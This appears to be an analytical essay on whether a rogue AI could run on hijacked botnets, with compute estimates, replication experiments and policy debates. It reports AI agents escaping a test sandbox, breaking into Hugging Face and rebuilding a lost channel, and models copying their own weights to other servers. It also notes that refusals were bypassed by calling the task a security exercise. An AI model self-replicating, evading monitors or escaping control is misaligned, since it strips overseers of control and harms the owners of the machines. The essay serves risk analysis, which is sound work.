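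Newer software can avoid splitting a model unnecessarily. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a system that can run a model on the user's own machine, send the request to another machine, or divide the model among several. If each machine has enough memory for the whole model, an operator can give each one a separate task, much as SETI@home did, and the links between them hardly matter.

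## How much AI computation past botnets would have supplied

If each hijacked machine runs a whole model, a botnet's capacity is close to the sum of its machines' separate capacities. Half a million personal computers with 2026 hardware would then supply as much AI computation as 5 to 2,900 Nvidia H100s. Three million cameras, routers and TV boxes would supply none, because none of them could hold a model of the size considered here. A large cloud cluster that criminals hijacked in 2025 would supply as much as about 1 to 32 H100s.

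These figures combine the sizes of past botnets with recent hardware, and they are not forecasts. The spam botnets of 2008 would have supplied nothing with the hardware of the time, because no home PC then had a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### The formula

usable capacity = M × o × g × s × u

M is the number of machines reported, o is the share online at one time, and g is the share with enough graphics memory for the model. Each machine with enough memory runs at speed s, and u is the achievable utilisation, the share of that speed that turns into useful work.

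If s is a fraction of an H100's speed, the answer is in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second. The ratio between two AI chips' speeds is usually similar at 16 bits, so the cases below use 16-bit speeds.

**Share online.** In the Torpig botnet, 27% of the machines counted over ten days were connected at the same time. In the second Kelihos botnet, the share was 12% of the machines counted over a week. Counting over a longer period would give a lower share.

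The best current data on graphics memory come from Valve's monthly survey of gaming PCs that use its Steam store. In November 2026, 17.07% of the surveyed PCs had 16 gigabytes and 2.32% had 24, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), so at least 19% had 16 gigabytes or more. The July survey had put that share at 36%, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular graphics* (2026).

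People's graphics cards did not change that much in four months. HotHardware attributed the high July figure to a quirk in how Steam examines PCs, and Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thought November's swings looked like a sampling error or a change in detection. Both surveys cover only gamers. Many home and office PCs have no separate graphics card, and owners of infected PCs seem to upgrade less often than average. The high value below is therefore 36%, which assumes every bot is a gaming PC, and the low value of 1% is a guess.

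Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Most recent gaming cards with 16 gigabytes of memory perform between 50 and 100 trillion, or about 5 to 10 percent as many.

**Utilisation.** No chip sustains its theoretical peak speed for long. Epoch AI assumes that a frontier data centre gets 30% of it during training. Here u is utilisation relative to an H100 in a data centre, because the aim is to compare hijacked machines with H100s. The volunteers' machines in the Pluralis training run were 63% as efficient as that H100. A hijacker who used only a quarter of each card to avoid notice would get a quarter of that, or about 16%. The cases below use 15% and 60%.

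### What fits on one consumer card

To run a model stored at four bits per weight, a graphics card needs half a gigabyte of memory per billion parameters, plus two to four gigabytes for the text the model is processing and for the display.

| Graphics memory | Share of Steam PCs, November 2026 | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35% | About 10 billion parameters |
| 12 GB | 21% | About 20 billion |
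| 16 GB | 17% | About 27 billion |
| 24 GB | 2% | About 40 billion |

Models of this size are already useful to criminals. One model in Palisade's replication tests had 27 billion parameters. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Small models are also improving quickly. Puri, a researcher at RAND, compared the test scores of more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a fixed average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. This probably overstates progress in practical ability, since developers can tune models for well-known tests.

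Puri also estimated the computation needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten Nvidia V100s, data-centre chips from 2017, would supply more than the highest of these estimates. Together they are about as fast as 1.3 H100s. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models below 30 billion parameters are good enough to run such campaigns, but a shortage of computing power would not prevent them.

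### Sending 20 gigabytes of weights

A 40-billion-parameter model at four bits per weight takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it from one home PC to another at 60 megabits a second, the typical home upload speed that Epoch AI uses, takes 160,000 / 60 ≈ 2,700 seconds, or about 44 minutes.

The model would need a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In a botnet of half a million gaming PCs with 27% online, about 3,100 of the online machines would have such a card. A single home PC would need three months to send the weights to each of them in turn. But if every machine passed on the weights after receiving them, the number of copies would double every 44 minutes, and all 3,100 machines would have the weights in about nine hours.

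Replacement machines would also need the file, but even if bots stayed only three and a half days, as machines did in the Pluralis run, a 44-minute transfer would take less than 1% of that time. Home connections therefore limit this kind of botnet much less than a botnet that splits a model across machines or trains a new model.

### Three hauls

The household devices are the three million that the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets had infected by March 2026. The half million PCs are about as many as Srizbi reportedly had in 2008. The cloud cluster is the largest in Oligo Security's report on the ShadowRay hijackings, with just over a thousand machines.

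The capacities are for a 27-billion-parameter model that needs 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

| Factor | Household devices | Personal computers | Cloud cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3 million | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Share online | 25% to 90% | 12% to 27% | 100% |
| Share with enough graphics memory | 0 | 1% to 36% | 1% to 10% |
| Speed per machine, in H100s | 0.00005 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.32 |
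| Utilisation | 15% to 60% | 15% to 60% | 40% to 100% |
| **Capacity, in H100-equivalents** | **0** | **4.5 to 2,900** | **1.3 to 32** |

The household devices would remain weak even with a much smaller model. Suppose two thirds of them were TV boxes, as in Kimwolf, and each ran a model with one or two billion parameters. With 90% online and 60% utilisation, they would match about 55 H100s. But that capacity would be split among 1.8 million slow copies of a model too weak for most difficult tasks.

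The cluster's hardware is uncertain because Oligo did not publish a full list. Its rental price would have covered about 100 Nvidia A100s at most, so at most about a tenth of the machines can have had one. The low value of 1% is again a guess. Utilisation is set at 40% on the assumption that the hijackers used only capacity the owner left idle. If all 1,000 machines had been AWS p4ds with eight A100s each, the cluster would have matched about 2,500 H100s, but renting it would have cost more than $200 million a year.

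For the PCs, the high result is almost 650 times the low one. Starting from the middle of every range, measured as a ratio, gives about 115 H100s. Changing one factor at a time from there shows how much each matters:

| Factor changed | Capacity at its low value | Capacity at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share with enough graphics memory | 19 | 690 |
| Utilisation | 57 | 230 |
| Share online | 76 | 170 |
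| Speed per machine | 81 | 160 |

Graphics memory matters far more than any other factor, and the amount needed depends on the model. The 40-billion-parameter model needs a 24-gigabyte card, which would reduce the highest estimate for the PCs from 2,900 H100s to about 190, or somewhat more because these cards are often faster. A model that fit in 8 gigabytes would let the operator use most gaming PCs, though each copy would be less capable.

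A total in H100-equivalents also doesn't show which models the hardware could run. A cluster of a hundred A100s could run several copies of Palisade's 122-billion-parameter model, because fast links would let a few chips share each copy. None of the PCs could fit that model on one card, even in the case where together they match 2,900 H100s, so they would instead run about 49,000 separate copies of the smaller model.

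Some work depends more on how fast a card reads its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. A cheaper 16-gigabyte card reads about 450 gigabytes a second, which is 0.13 of an H100's rate, but does only about 0.05 as much arithmetic. If every machine wrote one answer at a time, the PC botnet would equal nearly three times as many H100s as it does when compared by arithmetic. But an H100 can write many answers at once, reading each weight only once for all of them, so arithmetic is the fairer comparison for a busy data centre. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index from November 2026 that compares chips for inference by memory and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic.

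### Folding@home as 2,500 or 36,000 H100s

Dividing Folding@home's peak speed by the H100's gives very different answers at different precisions:

- at 16 bits: 2.43 × 10^18 / 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2,500 H100s
- at 32 bits: 2.43 × 10^18 / 6.7 × 10^13 ≈ 36,000 H100s

As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). But the H100 is almost fifteen times faster at 16 bits than at 32, because it has special circuits for the matrix multiplications used in AI, and its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does not use them.

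The larger number is how many H100s could have done Folding@home's own work, which mostly needed 32-bit precision. The smaller number is the better estimate for AI, because an H100 running a language model would use 16 bits or fewer. It may be somewhat too low, since some of the volunteers' graphics cards could also run faster at 16 bits. But few of the volunteers' cards had 16 gigabytes of memory in 2020, so most could not have held the 27-billion-parameter model.

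The choice of precision matters most in comparisons with data centres, whose capacity Epoch AI measures at 8 bits. The H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so dividing Folding@home's peak by the chip's 8-bit speed would give about 1,200 H100s. Comparing the 32-bit result of 36,000 with a data centre's 8-bit rating would make the volunteers' computing capacity look about thirty times larger than using the 8-bit result.

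### Compared with the world's AI chips

In May 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of around 20 million H100s, according to Josh You's Epoch AI article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total has grown since. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equal to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

The largest data centre in mid-2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated its computing capacity at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it.

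| Hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Three million household devices | 0 |
| One hijacked cloud cluster | 1.3 to 32 |
| Half a million PCs | 4.5 to 2,900 |
| Folding@home's peak, at 16 bits | 2,500 |
| New Carlisle, mid-2026 | About 700,000 |
| World stock, May 2026 | About 20 million |

Even the highest estimate of the PCs' computing power is less than half a percent of New Carlisle's and about one seven-thousandth of the world stock. Under the same generous assumptions, a botnet would have needed about 120 million gaming PCs to match New Carlisle's theoretical computing power.

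The comparison is less reassuring for tasks that need little computation. Ten V100s would have been enough for any of Puri's simulated campaigns, and the lowest estimate for the PCs is more than three times that computing power. Only a tiny fraction of the botnet's machines would need suitable graphics cards to run such a campaign.

People have also illegally bought far more AI hardware than any of these botnets would have supplied. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. Its median estimate, 660,000, is more than 200 times the highest figure for the half-million PCs.

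## Where the comparison with a rogue AI breaks down

A rogue AI running on hijacked machines would be easier to notice than a spam botnet, and far fewer machines could run it. But police could not arrest it, and it could look for another flaw when an owner patched the first. Two experiments in 2026 showed that AI models small enough to run on one or two data-centre chips can break into computers and start working copies of themselves there, although nobody was defending those computers.

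### Heavy loads on scarce machines

Running a language model burdens a machine far more than most botnet malware does. Air and colleagues list signs defenders could look for: large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips, newly started programs for serving a model, and network scans.

These signs would stand out on a home PC or an ordinary office server. They are much harder to notice at companies that work with AI, where staff copy large models and start such programs all the time. Those companies also own many of the best chips. A heavy load raises the risk of discovery, but discovery may still take a long time. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder, and intruders on some Ray clusters kept their access for months.

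An AI also has far fewer machines to choose from than a spammer, because it can only run on those with enough graphics memory. Servers with data-centre chips are expensive, so their owners have good reason to check who is using them, and cloud quotas limit how many an intruder can add. Losing a machine also matters more to an AI, since one running on 20 servers loses 5% of its capacity with the first server it loses, while a spammer with 100,000 bots hardly notices the loss of one.

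### A stronger response than spam drew

Spam did little harm to each recipient, and many botnets operated for years before anyone organised a takedown. Governments and companies would have much more reason to act against an AI that threatened the public.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had first used a makeshift message board to exchange passwords and attack methods. OpenAI staff had unknowingly wiped the board while fixing a server outage, but the agents found another way to communicate within two days, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*.

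OpenAI then slowed its research, including work on its newest model, to make sure it had the right safeguards, which no spam botnet had prompted a technology company to do. In August the office of Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, published *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), which called for a way to shut such systems down.

The break-in is weak evidence of how well an AI could keep control of computers. The agents' model ran on OpenAI's own hardware, so the company could stop them without finding any hijacked machines. The agents used exposed logins to get into at least four outside services, according to Lieu's office, but neither account mentions a copy of the model running on a stolen computer. The incident is better evidence that agents can restore a lost channel without instructions and that their developer can overlook them for some time,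 since they were loose on the internet for four days.

A strong response also depends on knowing what is attacking. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the US think tank RAND, participants played senior officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and working out who was behind the attack was one of their main needs.

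Governments fighting a rogue AI might accept damage that nobody would have accepted to stop spam. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers measures the United States could take alone against an AI that had already spread around the world. One is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The walls of data centres would weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

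Another measure is to disable the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the domain name system and could shut them down. But an AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses and do without domain names. Cutting cables and closing the main exchange points would slow traffic more reliably, though some of the many alternative routes would survive. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove its copies without using the internet.

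Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable in an extreme case, where an AI is already everywhere and can survive without human maintenance. The analysis leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres, which would be more practical if the AI depended on a limited number of powerful servers.

### Nobody to arrest

Kelihos did not return after 2017, most likely because its operator was arrested. An AI acting on its own would have no operator to arrest. If someone had released it deliberately, the police could arrest that person, but the copies would keep running, much as Mirai's code stayed in use after its creators pleaded guilty.

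This difference is smaller than it may seem, because police often failed to catch botnet operators too. Defenders largely defeated GameOver Zeus without an arrest by closing all of its operators' routes to the bots at once.

Human operators also quit when their business stops making money, as Coinhive's operators did. An AI whose main goal was to keep running might keep a botnet that earned nothing.

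A rogue AI would also need no staff. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has been the biggest limit on what cyberattacks achieve, and that AI will mainly ease this shortage.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues published the best test of how AI could change a worm. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices, each with at least one known type of weakness. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others. It used a freely downloadable language model from 2025 that fits on one 80-gigabyte A100 GPU. Software around the model divided the work into stages, kept notes and supplied relevant reference material.

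The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations.

Only 44% of the worm's individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but it spread anyway because other copies tried the same machine again with a different plan. A conventional worm would have repeated the same attack. This worm could also use flaws that became public after its model was trained. On three machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts after reading public descriptions of the flaws. Patching one flaw would not have stopped it, and owners would have had little time to patch new ones.

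But the worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because it consulted the model hundreds of times for each target. Mirai, by contrast, infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. Guan and colleagues point out that the worm's slowness gives defenders more time to respond, though faster models and chips will shorten that time.

The network was also much easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, and none was monitored or had antivirus software. The worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it controlled, using tools the researchers had written for it. But they deliberately gave it no way to hide, which a criminal would probably add.

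The main runs did not test whether the worm could sustain itself on stolen chips, because the researchers saved hardware by running its model on a shared pool of their own chips. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with graphics chips. The worm infected an average of 20.4 machines and could attack from them, but most could not have run its model. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm set up the model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

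### Models that copied their own weights

Air and colleagues did test the copying of weights. They gave an agent a single prompt to break into a particular server, find login details there and set up a copy of the model. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered questions. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, and the results below are from the first target.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Success in those runs |
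|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 of 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 of 82 | 33% |

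Claude and GPT had to copy Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. The rise from 6% to 81% between two versions of Claude took nine months, so newer models would probably do better.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. The 122-billion-parameter model succeeded 19% of the time in the first step, 9% in the second and 6% in the third, with a different kind of weakness to exploit in each. A chain of three would therefore succeed about once in a thousand times if each step allowed only one try, but a copy can keep trying. If each attempt takes an hour and 9% succeed, one copy could make about 20 more in ten days. It would need to find 240 suitable servers to attack, which would probably be the harder part.

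In another test, Air and colleagues started the 27-billion-parameter model on a rented server in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to servers in the United States, then Finland, then India, with no human help after the first prompt.

These targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw, suitable chips, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The prompt gave the agent the target's address, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could find a vulnerable server on the internet.

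Palisade's experiment also did not test whether a model would try to replicate on its own initiative. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had seen no unprompted attempts in its tests by the end of 2025, though models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Models refused in many of Palisade's runs, but describing the task as a security exercise could get around that.

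### Moving a botnet in six minutes

A criminal has already used an AI agent to rebuild part of a real botnet. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* is based on 200 records of a Russian-speaking man's sessions with Google's Gemini in March and April 2026. His botnet had only eight computers, all in a dental clinic. When security software began blocking the botnet's connections, he told the agent to study his notes on moving to a new command server.

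The agent had the new server running six minutes later, but no bots were connected to it. He took a break, and when he returned the agent worked out that some of the traffic was still going to the old server. He switched that off, and the bots reconnected 2 hours and 40 minutes after his first instruction. More than half of that time passed before he returned from the break, and a rogue AI would not have had to wait for him.

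The agent needed only three text files, about five kilobytes in total, to repeat the job. If police had seized the server, he could have rented another and asked the agent to set it up. Aisuru's operators seem to have struggled for weeks to replace their servers, so such help could make the quiet period after a takedown much shorter.

The agent would be less useful after a takedown that also cut the bots off from their operator. The dental clinic's computers could reach the new server because the criminal still controlled the web address they contacted. If defenders had taken that address, the agent would have had a working server that no bot could find. Trend Micro advises defenders to block a botnet's connections when they remove its server, then watch for bots trying to reconnect.

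A botnet operator who loses the bots still has to infect new computers. When one criminal asked an AI agent to write a self-spreading program, the agent refused, and he moved on to other tasks. This protection depends on the model, because people can remove the safety training from models they have downloaded.

### Renting or buying computers

A rogue AI with money might not need to steal the computers it runs on. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model would cost $24 to $48 a day. It would take 80 to 160 hijacked TV boxes to pay for one copy if each earned the 30 cents a day that a Kimwolf proxy might, or 1,500 to 3,000 computers mining at Smominru's 1.6 cents a day. Devices that could never run the model could therefore still pay for it, and the owner of the rented chip would see no unexpected load.

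Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, worries that if each copy of a rogue AI earns more than its chip costs, it could pay for another copy, and the number of copies would grow exponentially until something limited it. A likely limit, raised in one reply to the essay, is competition from people who also run AI services for profit. This competition would push the price of such work down towards the cost of the computation, leaving a rogue AI little money for growth unless it turned to crime.

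Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the authorities would struggle to stop an AI from committing crimes but would find it relatively easy to stop it from paying for chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubted this because the authorities would have to control the rental and sale of ordinary eight-chip servers. Hjalmar Wijk, of the AI evaluation group METR, thought an AI could also recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops or set up fake start-ups to order chips for it.

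Larger models would need more equipment. Wijk made a rough estimate for a model with 10 terabytes of weights running on 20 servers with eight H100s each. If the servers had to send each other about 32 kilobytes per token, a link of one gigabyte a second would limit them to about 30,000 tokens a second. If they reached half that rate, the chips would run at 20% to 25% of their peak speed. Wijk considered such a link borderline, yet it is about 130 times as fast as a typical home upload connection.

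At Palisade's prices, those 160 chips would cost between $3.5 million and $5.6 million a year. Storm's pharmacy spam would have brought in about $3.5 million in its best case. One successful criminal business could therefore roughly pay for one copy of a very large model, but hardly for many copies.

### Could anyone shut all of them down?

Segerie argued that an AI able to support itself and avoid detection might be impossible to eradicate. People would keep copies of its weights and could restart it, and one surviving copy would be enough for it to spread. Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm and might still leave copies on disconnected computers. Segerie estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to hide and resist shutdown would lead to a gradual, irreversible loss of human control.

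Ngo disagreed mainly about the danger. Ngo argued that rogue agents would live at the edges of society and constantly have to evade detection. To remain relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would attract police attention. Ngo was more worried about the millions of AI systems to which people would deliberately give sensitive work.

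Greenblatt agreed that rogue replication was not very convincing as a threat by itself, but thought it could interfere with other safety measures. If governments slowed AI development because it had become too dangerous, rogue agents might keep improving and overtake the companies. Ngo answered that a world able to organise such a slowdown could also hold back rogue agents. Greenblatt thought cutting them off completely might be considerably harder, and guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

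Greenblatt and Ngo also disagreed about how much a rogue AI would gain from having many copies. Greenblatt pointed out that rogue agents could have more skilled labour than any criminal organisation has ever had. Ngo replied that the more of this labour they used, the easier they would be to detect and shut down.

Wijk took a position between them. Like insurgent groups and hacker networks, AIs of roughly human ability could be hard to eliminate if they worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security. But Wijk expected the world to keep these AIs away from most chips, and did not claim that they could get even 5% of the supply or cause a disaster by replicating. METR reached a similar view in a 2024 post, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR thought shutting down well-hidden groups of rogue AIs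 would probably be impractical, but gave the threat a lower priority than other AI capabilities.

Much of this dispute comes from treating survival and scale as one question. Botnets support Segerie's view that malware can be very hard to eradicate, although the longest-lived infections put little load on their machines. They also support Ngo's view that an AI running on hijacked machines would be far behind the leading companies. But Ngo's argument matters less if an AI can do serious harm without keeping up with those companies. For example, a small number of chips would be enough to run a disinformation or phishing campaign.

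### Defenders can use AI too

The methods in Guan and colleagues' worm could also help owners find weaknesses in their own networks before an intruder does. The researchers suggest combining this with faster patch testing and with dividing networks into sections, so that an infected machine can reach only a few others. A network's owner can let such a tool examine every machine, while an intruder has to explore from outside.

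AI can also monitor other AI, with mixed results. OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says this system would have alerted them more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Anthropic tested its own monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. Both systems monitor agents on the company's own computers and would help little once a model was running elsewhere.

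Vermeer discusses two kinds of program that could pursue a rogue AI onto hijacked machines. One would spread like a worm and use up the computing power the AI needs, much as rival cryptominers compete for the same server. The other would search for and delete copies of the AI. Defenders could run this second program on whole data centres, while the AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But defenders would also have to keep the program under control, and the necessary restrictions might make it too weak to defeat the AI.

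Such a program would also enter computers without their owners' consent. The FBI's warrants for removing malware gave it no authority abroad, but a rogue AI could spread across borders.

Controls built into AI chips would let the authorities disable a stolen server without breaking into it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid licence, which the authorities could withdraw, according to Axios. But a hijacked chip would keep its owner's licence until someone noticed the intruder, and the proposal would require cooperation between the countries that have such chips. It also wouldn't affect chips already in use that lack these controls.
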